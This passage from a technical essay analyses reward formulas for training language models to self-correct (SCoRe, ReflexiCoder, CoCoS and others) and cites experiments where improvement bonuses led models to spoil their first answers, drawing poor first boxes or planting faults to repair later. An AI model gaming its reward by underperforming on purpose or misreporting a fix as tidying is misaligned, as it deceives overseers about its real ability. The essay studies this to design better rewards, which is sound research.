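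The improvement signal also departs from the safe form because the scores in the middle of a run no longer cancel. One reason is the tanh function, which limits the signal from large changes. A fall of 0.4 gives a signal of −1.00 to two decimal places, while two rises of 0.2 give +0.96 each. If a program's scores go from 0.8 to 0.4, then to 0.6 and back to 0.8, the three signals add up to +0.93, even though the score ends where it began. With equal weights, they average +0.31.

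Weights that grow over time create a similar imbalance. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and then returns to 0.8, the two changes give equal and opposite signals, but the later rise has a weight of 0.55, against 0.45 for the fall. The weighted average is about +0.10. A rise followed by an equal fall gives −0.10. In the longer example, ReflexiCoder's weights increase the average from 0.31 to 0.44. These amounts are small in the full reward, where the signal has a weight of 0.25, but they have the same cause as the bicycle's circles, because a run can gain reward from a detour that ends where it began.

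The third departure is the fixed penalty for no change. Two answers with the same score have the same potential, so the difference in potential is 0. The stagnation penalty still subtracts 1, and no later step offsets it. If every answer scores 0.8, the signal averages −1 however many revisions the model makes.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had language models write reward functions for agents in grid puzzles and simulated robot tasks. Because these functions may include terms such as stagnation penalties, which Wang and colleagues treat as outside the theorem, they do not guarantee that the best policies stay the same. They warn that even a one-time bonus may change which run an agent prefers, and that bonuses at every step can favour longer runs.

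In their experiments, adding rewards without a guarantee hurt performance on one puzzle and greatly improved it on a larger version. In the small puzzle, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, it succeeded 99.8 percent of the time with no added reward. With a reward function that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt, success fell to 85.3 percent on average and varied widely between training runs. On the larger version, success rose from 2.3 percent without an added reward to 97.6 percent after the language model had revised its reward function using measurements from training. These figures are for whole reward functions, so they do not isolate the effect of a stagnation penalty.

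### The algebra of SCoRe's bonus

Leaving aside the penalties for drifting from the original model, the rewards for the two answers in SCoRe's second stage add up to

r0 + r1 + α(r1 − r0) = (1 − α)r0 + (1 + α)r1

With α = 10, this total is −9r0 + 11r1. Lowering first-answer accuracy by one percentage point therefore raises the total whenever final accuracy falls by less than 9/11 (about 0.82) of a point.

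The table shows the effect in a group of four runs, one for each combination of right and wrong. It lists the group-relative advantages GRPO would compute if it applied the total to whole runs, alongside those for the final score alone.

| Scores (r0, r1) | SCoRe total | Advantage from the total | Advantage from the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 11 | +1.41 | +1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | +0.14 | +1 |
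| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | −9 | −1.41 | −1 |

With the SCoRe total, the advantages of the two wrong first answers no longer cancel. They average +0.63, and those of the two right first answers average −0.63, so training would directly reinforce wrong first answers.

SCoRe avoids this because Kumar and colleagues set the discount factor to zero. If the discount applies once between the two answers, the credit for the first answer is

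r0 + γ[r1 + α(r1 − r0)] = (1 − γα)r0 + γ(1 + α)r1

At γ = 0 this is r0, so a correct first answer earns full credit and the bonus has no effect. At γ = 1 and α = 10 it is the total above. In their experiment with γ = 0.8 and α = 1, it is 0.2r0 + 1.6r1. A correct first answer still earned a little credit there, so the collapse they observed does not show what happens when the reward penalises a correct first answer, which requires γα > 1. The next section covers experiments in which first answers did get worse.

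For the second answer, the −αr0 in the bonus acts only as a baseline. Because r0 is fixed before the model writes its revision y, this part contributes

−αr0 · Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = −αr0 · ∇Σ π(y) = −αr0 · ∇1 = 0

to the expected update, where the sum runs over all possible revisions. The first step uses the fact that π∇log π equals ∇π, and the second that the probabilities always add up to 1. The part that remains is 11r1.

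In the expected update derived from the published objective and settings, a correct revision counts the same whether it repairs a wrong answer or keeps a right one. Any help the bonus gives against collapse therefore has to come from the greater weight on revision, or from subtracting r0, which can reduce noise. This derivation differs from the account in Kumar and colleagues' paper, which describes the bonus as a way to emphasise changes in correctness and bias training towards self-correction.

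Multiplying the second answer's reward by eleven also makes the ordinary penalty for drifting from the original model eleven times weaker relative to that reward. The ablation does not separate the effect of this larger weight from the effect of comparing the two answers, because removing the bonus lowered the weight on the second answer from 11 to 1 and dropped the −10r0 term at the same time. Rewarding the second answer with 11r1 and leaving out r0 would show how much the comparison contributes.

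### Potentials and gates in language-model training

Potential-based shaping for language models is still mostly a proposal. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate, at every token, how much text is still to come. Its output lies between −1 and 0 and approaches 0 near the end of the text. They suggest using this output as a potential, set to exactly 0 when the text ends. Each token that brings the end closer would then earn a small reward, but the sum of these rewards over the whole text would depend only on the starting point. A direct length penalty, by contrast, changes the training objective. The paper uses the estimates only to predict and steer length in already trained models, and does not train a model with the shaped reward.

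They also advise freezing the potential before reinforcement learning begins because, they warn, the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. The drawback is that their estimator predicts the length of text from a particular model, so it becomes less accurate as that model changes. Müller and Kudenko are less worried, since they accept the extension to changing potentials and recompute the shaped rewards of stored experience after each update. Both positions fit the telescoping sum, which needs consistent values within a run but not throughout training.

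Another approach, already in use, gives extra reward only for correct answers. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to rate the quality of reasoning and used the rating in GRPO training. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets between 0.8 and 1 depending on the rating. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 27.9 percent on five science and general reasoning benchmarks with the plain right-or-wrong reward and 31.8 percent with the rating added.

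The paper states a theorem that this gate preserves the best policies. The formula supports this for a model that can answer every question correctly, because any wrong answer would lower its reward. But some correct answers still earn more than others under the gated reward, so a policy that was best under the plain reward may not be best under the new one. A model that cannot always be right may also earn more by giving up some accuracy for higher ratings. Being right 95 percent of the time with the lowest ratings earns 0.76, while being right 90 percent of the time with the highest ratings earns 0.90.

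This kind of gate would not fix an improvement bonus that measures change from the first answer. A run that goes from wrong to right ends with a correct answer, so it passes the gate and gets the bonus, while a run that was right from the start also passes but gets no bonus.

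## Does paying for improvement teach a model to spoil its first answer?

Some rewards for improvement can teach a model to spoil its first answer. In two published experiments that rewarded the gain from the first answer to the second, the first answers got worse. A third group of researchers reports seeing the same exploit in its own code. Yet several other models improved their first answers under rewards that in theory favour a wrong one. The outcome seems to depend on how often the model can repair a wrong answer and whether the first answer also receives part of the bonus.

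### What ReflexiCoder's formula pays for

ReflexiCoder's published formula gives its highest reward to a run that begins with a failing program and repairs it in one revision. The table applies the formula to seven runs. A score of 1 means the program passes every test, and 0 means it passes none.

| Scores | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | The first revision repairs the program | 3.75 |
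| 0, 1, 1 | The first revision repairs it, the second tidies it | 3.12 |
| 0, 0, 1 | The second revision repairs it | 3.02 |
| 1, 1 | The program is correct throughout | 2.51 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | The third revision repairs it | 2.28 |
| 0, 0 | The repair fails | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | The revision breaks a correct program | −0.25 |

Suppose a model knows how to write a correct program. If it writes that program first and leaves it intact, it earns 2.51. If it writes a failing program first, it earns 3.75 when the repair succeeds and 0.75 when it fails. For a repair rate p, the average is

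0.75 + 3p

which passes 2.51 at p = 0.59. Spoiling the first program therefore pays if the model can repair it more than about 59 percent of the time. The threshold is lower for a model that sometimes breaks correct programs. If revision breaks 5 percent of them, it falls to 54 percent.

Some details make spoiling less attractive. The instructions tell the model to reflect again after fixing a bug, so a run that follows them would score 0, 1, 1. This raises the repair rate above which spoiling is worthwhile to 74 percent. Repairing a small fault also earns less reward than repairing a large one. A first program that fails one test in ten earns 2.79 after a successful repair, so planting such a fault increases the expected reward only if the model repairs it more than 86 percent of the time. But a model should find it easier to repair a fault it planted than one it made by accident.

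These thresholds assume that the model would certainly succeed if it tried its best on the first answer, which is rarely true. Suppose its best program is right half the time, revision never breaks a correct program, and when its best program is wrong, revision fixes it 20 percent of the time. If the model tries its best straight away, its final program is right 60 percent of the time and its average reward is 1.93. If it writes a useless program first and its best program second, its average reward rises to 2.25, even though its final program is right only 50 percent of the time.

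The group-relative advantage can enlarge the effect. If four runs all end with a correct program after one revision and only one began with a failing program, that run gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. With whole-run credit, this update makes the three correct first programs less likely.

Jiang and colleagues say the incentive favors a correct first program, and they credit it for the model's strong results when it writes only one. But under their formula, a correct first program receives a lower reward than every other run in the table except those that need three revisions or end with a failing program.

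This calculation from a published formula shows what the reward favours, but Jiang and colleagues report no sign that the trained model spoils its first programs.

### Changing the weight on the first score

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, varied this incentive directly. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write a short Python program and then revise it once without feedback. Their method, CoCoS, scores each program by the share of tests it passes and gives the whole run the reward

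R = γ·r0 + (r1 − r0) = r1 − (1 − γ)·r0

Although γ is called a discount factor, here it sets how much of the first answer's score the reward adds back after subtracting it. Training compares two runs on the same problem and applies the result to both answers in each run, so the first answer gets as much credit for the improvement as the second.

The table gives the reward for each combination of right and wrong answers at the four values they tried. The last column gives the repair rate above which a model that is sure of a correct first answer would earn more by spoiling it.

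| γ | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | Spoiling pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | never |

With γ at 0, the reward is the second score minus the first. Cho and colleagues found that training often raised this difference by lowering the first score. They call this deliberate, but learning curves can show only that the first score fell. The formula is enough to explain the fall, because a lower first score raises the reward if the second score stays the same.

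With γ at 1, only the second score counts. The two answers became closely tied and the model did not learn to correct itself, much like the behaviour collapse that Kumar and colleagues found in larger models. With γ at 2, the reward is the sum of the two scores, and training became unstable. Cho and colleagues suggest that the summed reward did not show which answer had earned it, and they did not pursue this setting further.

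They chose 0.5 to balance the quality of the first answer against the improvement in the second. This setting still subtracts half of the first score. Its threshold of 50 percent is lower than ReflexiCoder's 59 percent, so in theory it gives a confident model slightly more incentive to spoil its first answer.

First answers nevertheless improved. The table shows first-answer accuracy on the 500 test problems of MBPP, in percent.

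| Model | Original model, prompted with three examples | Before reinforcement learning, no examples | After CoCoS, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.8 | 9.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.6 | 10.4 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 46.4 | 16.6 | 48.2 |

Much of Qwen's rise from 9.0 to 45.0 percent may be ability the model already had. Cho and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on other programming problems, so that its output would run as code, and then prompted it without examples. The original Qwen model had already reached 43.8 percent with three worked examples in its prompt. Llama's gain is harder to explain this way, because Llama ended almost 30 points above its original model.

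On two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and ODEX, first-answer accuracy rose in five of six comparisons with the models before reinforcement learning. In the sixth, DeepSeek-Coder on ODEX, it fell from 27.3 to 26.2 percent. First answers can therefore improve even when the reward subtracts part of the first score, at least in models of this size.

### Removing an outside baseline

A second experiment, in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3-VL-Instruct-4B to find part of an object in a picture, such as the handle of a mug. The model draws a box around the part, criticises its own answer, states whether the box needs adjusting and gives a final box. The main score measures overlap, from 0 to 1, by dividing the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover.

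Their reward counts this overlap twice, once for the first box and once for the final box, each with a weight of 2. It then adds an improvement bonus, but the final box has to beat more than the first one:

bonus = max(0, 2·r1 − 2·max(r0, b))

Here b is the overlap that SAM3, a separate image-segmentation model, achieved on the same query before training began. A model that draws a useless first box still has to beat SAM3 to earn the bonus. If the final box is worse than the first, the model loses twice the difference in overlap.

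Mehrab and colleagues then trained a version without b, so that the final box had to beat only the model's own first box. The first box's overlap rose early in training and later collapsed towards zero. They conclude that the model had learned to draw poor first boxes to leave more room for improvement. With SAM3 back in the formula, the quality of the first box stayed stable.

It isn't clear exactly what this version rewarded. Mehrab and colleagues say it tests whether both the separate reward on the first box and the SAM3 baseline are needed, but they describe removing only the baseline. The table shows why this matters by adding up the overlap terms for a final box with an overlap of 0.8, on a query where SAM3 reached 0.6.

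| Reward | First box at 0 | First box at 0.6 | First box at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| No SAM3 baseline, first box still rewarded | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| No SAM3 baseline, first box not rewarded | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

If the first box kept its own reward, a worse first box lowered that reward by as much as it raised the improvement bonus. The overlap terms then depend only on the final box, so they neither encourage nor discourage a poor first box, and the collapse would be drift that the reward did not prevent. If the first box had no reward of its own, the model had a strong incentive to spoil it, and the explanation from Mehrab and colleagues fits well. Both readings are reasons to protect the first answer, but only in the second is the model responding to a reward for spoiling it.

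In the full design, a useless first box lowers the reward by 1.2 points in this example. Above SAM3's level the reward is flat, so the model gains nothing by making its first box worse or better. This protection fails when SAM3 finds nothing, because b is then 0 and the final box again has to beat only the first. Mehrab and colleagues also give bonuses for improving the exact position of the box and of a point inside the part. These bonuses have no outside baseline even in the full design, but they also reward the first answer separately on both measures, which cancels the gain from starting badly.

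### An exploit found in the authors' own code

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to hold or change an answer when someone argues against it. The model answers a question, writes the strongest case it can against its own answer, judges whether the answer proposed in that case is correct, and then gives a final answer. A correct first answer earns 1 point, a correct judgment 0.4, and a correct final answer 1. The final answer earns 2 points if the first answer and the opposing one are both wrong, because the model then has to find a new answer instead of choosing between two.

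They point out that rewarding a model for correcting a flawed first answer creates an obvious exploit, since the model can make that answer worse so that there is always something to correct. They add that this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase". In their appendix on the subject, they give no figures for the episode and don't say which version of the reward produced it.

Under the published weights, a model gains nothing by spoiling its first answer. A run that is right throughout, with a correct ruling, earns 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. A run that starts wrong, faces a wrong objection and finds the right answer also earns 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. If the objection was right, the same recovery earns 1.4, and a run that never recovers earns at most 0.4. The exploit may therefore have arisen under other weights.

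Abbasloo and Cheng argue that each trained model must be shown not to spoil its first answer. They compared first-answer accuracy at the same training step across versions of the model and found that it did not fall in those trained on the exchange of arguments. They are cautious about this result because accuracy rose in every version, including one that ran the exchange but rewarded only the first answer. They also measured how often the final answer repeated the opposing one, since copying could produce a gain without any judgement. That share was 69 percent in the version with no reward for the final answer, and about 39 to 42 percent in the versions that rewarded a correct ruling.

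A comparison with a model trained only to answer once is more informative, since it shows how good first answers become without a bonus. The figures below are first-answer accuracy in percent, averaged over nine benchmarks.

| Base model | Before training | Trained to answer once | Trained on the full exchange | Trained with SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 54.1 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 27.0 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 32.9 |

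The full exchange did not measurably reduce first-answer accuracy on either model. Every version used the same prompt for the first answer, with no indication that an objection would follow, so a model that had learned to spoil its first answers would have done so here too, and its accuracy would have dropped.

The last column comes from their own training runs of SCoRe, with the original bonus weight of 10. First answers improved on both models but lagged by about four points on Gemma. The incentive to spoil first answers might have caused this lag, but the evidence is thin. SCoRe's three training runs on Gemma had a standard deviation of 3.7 points. During training, its first answers also broke the required format about 5 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for the other versions.

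It is also unclear whether the first answer was credited with the bonus in these runs. Abbasloo and Cheng write that rewards are "per turn, with no discounting across turns". This could mean that each answer is credited only with its own reward, as in the original SCoRe, or that the first answer also receives full credit for later rewards. First answers held up well in the original, but they never received credit for the bonus there, so that result is weak evidence of how they would fare if they did.

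### Why the incentive may not show

Even when a reward favours spoiling in principle, training can still improve first answers, because it responds to the runs the model actually produces. For example, after Cho and colleagues trained their Qwen model, revision repaired 20 percent of its wrong first answers on MBPP and broke 4 percent of the right ones. If we count each program as either right or wrong, these rates give the following average rewards.

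| γ | Average reward after a right first answer | Average reward after a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

With γ at 0.5, runs that start right still earn more than runs that start wrong, so training reinforces right first answers. Setting γ to 0 reverses this, and training then works against right first answers. Both results match what Cho and colleagues observed. The estimate is rough, since it uses test results from the end of training and doesn't account for the fact that problems answered correctly at first tend to be easier. Still, it suggests that training at γ = 0.5 favored right first answers because the model was poor at repairing wrong ones. If the model repaired more than about 46 percent of its wrong answers, the same reward would favor wrong first answers, and a stronger model could reach that rate.

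The model also has to come across the exploit before training can reinforce it. The exploit is to write a fault that the model knows how to repair, but most of its early wrong answers are genuine mistakes that it cannot find. Until it happens to write a wrong answer and then correct it, no run earns extra reward from a bad start. With two runs per problem, as in CoCoS, or four, as in the work by Mehrab and colleagues, this may take a long time. In Mehrab and colleagues' experiment without the SAM3 baseline, the first boxes improved before they collapsed, so they would have reported an improvement if they had stopped training earlier.

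The model uses the same weights to write the first answer and the revision, so training one also changes the other, which makes the results harder to interpret. Cho and colleagues trained a comparison model, Turn-RL, only on the revision, using first answers collected beforehand and kept fixed, so nothing in its training rewarded or penalised the first answers it would write itself. The Qwen version's first-answer accuracy on MBPP still rose from 9.0 to 46.4 percent, slightly higher than with CoCoS. A rise in first-answer accuracy can therefore come from learning to write better programs in general, and it could hide a smaller loss caused by the bonus.

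A drop in first-answer accuracy also proves little. On ODEX, the same model's first-answer accuracy fell from 21.2 to 10.9 percent, and revision then raised it to 24.6 percent. This looks like a model spoiling its first answer and then repairing it, but the pattern came from training that gave the first answer no credit.

Penalising changes to the first answer can fail when the same weights produce both answers. Cho and colleagues tried this penalty, from SCoRe's first training stage, on the small Qwen model. The penalty grew out of control and the reward fell to zero. Before training, the model had left its first answer almost unchanged in 93 percent of the cases where its second answer was wrong, compared with 32 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Cho and colleagues suggest that when the second answer is nearly a copy of the first, a penalty that holds the first in place also holds the second.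 Training did not collapse in a version of Qwen that they had first fine-tuned to make larger changes.

The available accuracy figures don't show whether ReflexiCoder learned to spoil its first programs. Jiang and colleagues explain that the model writes and revises in the trained format only when instructed to reflect. It might also spoil its first programs only under those instructions, and the single-program tests, which omit them, would not detect this. The results tables give the accuracy of single programs and of final programs after revision, but not of the first programs in runs with revision.

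The number of revisions is weak evidence that the trained model tries to be right the first time. It nearly always stopped after one revision, which under the instructions means that it judged its first program correct. But the published reward has no term that compares this judgement with how the revision changes the score. A model could declare a failing program correct, fix it in a revision presented as tidying, and still receive the full 3.75.

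## Do these terms protect a good answer or push the model to give it up?

These terms can do both. ReflexiCoder's reward strongly favours leaving a perfect program intact, but when a program still fails some tests, the reward is higher for making it slightly worse than for leaving it unchanged. In experiments, models turned few right answers into wrong ones when training scored the revision itself, but it isn't clear how much a separate penalty for declines helped. A penalty that outweighs the reward for a repair can also teach a model to refuse corrections it should accept.

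### A small loss costs less than no change

Suppose a program passes 10 of 20 tests and the model revises it once. The table applies ReflexiCoder's published formula to five possible results. Each run also earns 1 point for its format.

| Tests passed after revision | From the improvement signal | From the efficiency term | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +0.19 | +0.10 | 1.29 |
| 11 | +0.12 | +0.05 | 1.17 |
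| 10 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 9 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.83 |
| 8 | −0.19 | −0.10 | 0.71 |

Losing a test earns more than standing still. The stagnation penalty is a fixed amount, while the decline penalty starts near zero and grows with the size of the loss. A run whose score falls by d loses

0.25 · tanh(10d) + d

and this reaches the stagnation penalty of 0.25 at d = 0.082. Declines of up to about 8 percentage points therefore cost less than no change. With 20 tests, that covers the loss of one test. With 100 tests it covers the loss of eight, and a program that loses only one of them earns 0.97.

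The gap widens if the model breaks a test and then repairs it. A run that passes 10, 9 and 10 tests earns 1.01, while a run that passes 10 tests all three times earns 0.75. The first run loses little by breaking the test because the penalty for the decline and the bonus for the repair nearly cancel. Jiang and colleagues intended the sine in their cycle penalty to break up such loops, but because of the stagnation penalty, switching between two wrong programs earns more than repeating one.

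How much this matters depends on what the partly working program is worth. If only a fully correct program is useful, little is lost by editing one that fails half its tests, and a revision that fixes everything earns 3.25. The model also isn't shown the test results, so it can't easily aim for a loss of exactly one test. It could instead learn a cruder strategy of continuing to make substantial edits whether or not it has found a fault.

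The incentive has the most effect on hard problems that no run in the group solves. If three of four runs still pass 10 tests after revising and the fourth drops from 10 to 9, the fourth gets a group-relative advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training reinforces the edit that broke a test. If one of the three unchanged runs had gained a test instead, the run that lost one would get −0.24, and training would discourage that edit.

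### Breaking a correct program and restoring it

When a program already passes every test, the reward mostly works as intended. A model that keeps the program correct through one revision earns 2.51, and one that breaks it completely earns −0.25. The improvement signal accounts for only 0.26 of that difference. The rest comes from the rewards for final success and from the efficiency term, which also subtracts any drop in score.

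There is an exception in runs with two revisions.

| Scores | Weighted improvement signal | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | +0.100 | 2.025 |
| 1, 1, 1 | +0.050 | 2.013 |
| 1, 1 | +0.050 | 2.513 |

Breaking the program and restoring it earns slightly more than keeping it correct. The fall and the recovery are equally large, but the recovery comes later and has a weight of 0.55, while the fall has a weight of 0.45. The difference of 0.10 is twice the reward for leaving a perfect program perfect. Raising that reward from 0.05 to 0.10 would be just enough to remove the advantage. A fall of less than about 5.5 percentage points, however, earns less than keeping the program correct.

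The gap of 0.012 is tiny, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify it. If four runs each make two revisions, and three stay correct throughout while the fourth breaks and then restores its program, the fourth gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. This happens only if every run has the same length and ends correctly. If one of the three steady runs stops after a single revision, it gets +1.73 instead. The run that breaks and restores its program then gets −0.54 and the other two get −0.60 each, so training discourages those three runs.

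Breaking a program in order to repair it is also risky. If the second revision fails to restore the program, the run scores −0.25, so this strategy raises the average reward only if the repair succeeds about 99.5 percent of the time. The trained model would seldom have had the chance to try it, since it almost always revised exactly once. The formula's more serious flaw is how it treats the loss of a single test in a failing program, because exploiting that requires neither a second revision nor a successful repair.

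### Partial credit and broken tests in CoCoS

CoCoS also scores programs by the share of tests passed, but it has no stagnation penalty. For a given first program, every lost test lowers the reward, so an unchanged score always earns more than a lower one. Cho and colleagues compared this partial credit with an all-or-nothing score, which gives zero to any program that fails a test, so a failing program that drops from two passing tests to one still gets zero. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each and counted how many individual test results changed between the two programs. The figures are percentages.

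| Test set | Broken, all-or-nothing | Broken, partial credit | Repaired, all-or-nothing | Repaired, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.4 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| HumanEval | 5.0 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 4.7 |
| ODEX | 3.9 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 34.2 |

On MBPP, the model broke fewer tests and made slightly more repairs with partial credit. On HumanEval, repairs fell by half along with the breakages, so the model seems to have become more cautious there without getting better at choosing what to change. Accuracy rose by three points from the first program to the second under either reward.

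The ODEX figures are unreliable. For the all-or-nothing reward, the table lists 3.9 percent of tests as broken, but the figure in the paper's text is around 40 percent of the tests that had passed. The lower figure is more plausible because accuracy under that reward rose from 23.0 to 25.7 percent during revision, which would be hard to achieve while breaking 40 percent of the passing tests. The 34.2 percent of tests repaired also looks high for a 5.9-point rise in accuracy.

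Another comparison suggests that the protection comes mainly from scoring the revision. Turn-RL, the version trained only to revise first programs collected in advance, used the same reward as CoCoS. The scores of those first programs were fixed, so subtracting part of them couldn't change which revision earned the most. Yet Turn-RL turned correct programs into incorrect ones on 1.8 percent of MBPP problems with Qwen and 0.8 percent with DeepSeek-Coder, the same rates as CoCoS. Self-Corrector, a separate model that learned to revise by imitating corrections, did so on 6.2 and 8.8 percent.

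### How sure must a model be before it changes an answer?

A model that revises without feedback has to act on a guess. Suppose it has a new answer in mind, exactly one of the two answers is right, and the new one is right with probability q. Let H be the reward it loses by giving up a right answer, and C the reward it gains by correcting a wrong one. Changing pays on average when qC is greater than (1 − q)H, which means

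q > H / (H + C)

The table gives this threshold for several rewards, counting each answer as simply right or wrong.

| Reward | H | C | Change if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final correctness only | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| SCoRe, second stage | 11 | 11 | 50% |
| ReflexiCoder, one revision | 2.76 | 3.00 | 48% |
| Final correctness, with 1 point taken off for spoiling a right answer | 2 | 1 | 67% |

SCoRe's bonus leaves the threshold at 50 percent, because its penalty for breaking a correct answer is no larger than its reward for fixing a wrong one. ReflexiCoder's reward gives the model a slight incentive to change its answer.

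Only a one-sided penalty encourages extra caution about revising. The model loses fewer right answers because it keeps more of its answers, including wrong ones it could have corrected. A model that gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones can lose fewer right answers and still correct as many wrong ones.

### Holding an answer against an argument

Abbasloo and Cheng tried to train this judgement directly. In their exchange, described in the previous section, the model argues against its own answer, rules on the argument, and then answers again. It argues against both right and wrong answers and never sees the reference answer. Training rewards only the answers and the ruling, so the model gains nothing by making weak objections.

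Abbasloo and Cheng's reward includes two penalties of 0.5. One applies when the model gives up a right first answer and ends with a wrong one. The other applies when its first answer is wrong, the objection contains the right one and the model still ends with a wrong one. They made the penalties equal because, they argue, penalising only the first error would make answers stable but weaken the model's ability to revise them. H and C, as defined above, are both 1.5, so the threshold stays at 50 percent.

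They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B on 476 questions that the original Qwen model answered correctly between 5 and 60 percent of the time, or on a set chosen the same way. They then tested each model on 327 other questions against 17 challengers: 15 outside models, a frozen copy of the original model, and the tested model's own objections. The first answer to each question stayed fixed while each challenger argued against it.

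"Held" and "Yielded" in the table are both shares of cases in which the model's final answer was right. "Held" covers cases where the first answer was right and the objection was wrong, and "Yielded" covers cases where the first answer was wrong and the objection was right. Final accuracy covers all cases.

| Model and training | Held | Yielded | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 53.3 | 84.1 | 63.5 |
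| Qwen, accuracy only | 50.0 | 83.6 | 63.2 |
| Qwen, Revise-RL | 48.5 | 86.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen, SCoRe | 49.1 | 86.1 | 63.1 |
| Qwen, full exchange | 88.9 | 53.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma, original | 25.1 | 93.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma, accuracy only | 21.1 | 92.8 | 51.0 |
| Gemma, Revise-RL | 23.4 | 93.2 | 52.9 |
| Gemma, SCoRe | 28.9 | 90.2 | 54.0 |
| Gemma, full exchange | 89.5 | 55.4 | 67.4 |

The original Gemma model gave way to most objections, whether they were right or wrong. The original Qwen model gave way to most of the right ones and nearly half of the wrong ones. Training on the full exchange raised final accuracy by 12.3 points on Qwen and 15.4 on Gemma. When Qwen had to defend its answer over three rounds of its own objections, the trained model was right every time on 70.0 percent of questions, compared with 50.2 percent for the original.

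Revise-RL is the most direct test of a decline penalty here. The model was trained to review its own answer, with a reward for the final answer and a penalty for abandoning a right one, but its training included no opposing arguments. When challenged, it kept its right answers slightly less often than the original model did. SCoRe did no better on Qwen and only slightly better on Gemma. In its original experiments, however, SCoRe sharply cut the right-to-wrong rate on MATH when the model reviewed its own work. The protection learned in self-review doesn't seem to carry over to arguments, but this is little evidence against a decline penalty in ordinary self-refinement.

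The penalties alone don't explain the success of the full exchange either. Abbasloo and Cheng kept the exchange the same and trained Qwen once with each version of the reward. When they rewarded both answers for correctness and left out the penalties and the ruling, the model ended up right on 68.2 percent of questions. Adding the two penalties, along with a larger reward for finding a new answer and a strict format rule, lowered this to 59.9 percent. When they also required a ruling on the objection and rewarded a correct one, accuracy rose to 72.2 percent.

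None of the versions tested keeps the ruling while removing every penalty for giving up a right answer, so how much the penalties contribute is unknown. Requiring the ruling matters more than rewarding it. Across three training runs per version, Qwen gave up a right answer because of its own objection on 1.0 percent of all questions with the full reward and on 2.9 percent when the ruling was required but not rewarded, compared with 10.3 percent for the original model.

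Training for accuracy alone may even make models more likely to give up correct answers when challenged. Over 290 training steps, Qwen's first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6 to 71.4 percent, while the rate at which it gave up correct answers under challenge rose from 31.8 to 38.9 percent. That rate varied a good deal between checkpoints, but the upward trend over 30 of them was statistically clear. This version answered only once during training, so its reward did not cover how it responded to objections. Abbasloo and Cheng write that accuracy-only training increasingly discards correct answers and recovers them, but they report measurements only for the discarding.

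### When a model refuses a correction

Training with the full exchange made both models less likely to change their answers. Qwen accepted 84.1 percent of correct objections to its wrong answers before training and 53.3 percent after. Part of its gain in final accuracy comes from the test itself, which had about three times as many cases where the model should keep its answer as cases where it should change it.

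Averaging the rates of holding and yielding removes that advantage. When Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the same first answers and objections, this average rose from 68.7 to 73.8 percent for Qwen and from 59.0 to 76.2 percent for Gemma. The models got better at telling good objections from bad ones, but Qwen's improvement was less than half as large as its rise in final accuracy.

Resisting a challenger that is usually right can lower a model's overall accuracy. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest challenger by this measure, argued against Gemma's answers, the original Gemma's final answers were right 76.3 percent of the time and the trained version's 72.3 percent. Against the same challenger, Qwen's accuracy was still 3.5 points higher with training than without.

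The size of the penalties controls this balance. Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for refusing a right objection from 0.5 to 2, which lowers the threshold for changing an answer from 50 to 33 percent. The share of right answers that Qwen kept fell from 89.4 to 84.1 percent, and the share of right objections it accepted rose from 58.3 to 64.8 percent. The average of the two rates barely changed, so the heavier penalty made the model change its answers more often but did not make it better at telling right objections from wrong ones.

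Training in only one direction can have much worse results. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to prefer the better of two replies taken from debates about trivia questions. One version learned only to resist bad arguments, another only to accept good ones, and a third learned from an equal mix of both. The resist-only version of Llama-3.1-70B adopted false claims in 15.1 percent of cases, compared with 60.8 percent for the original model.

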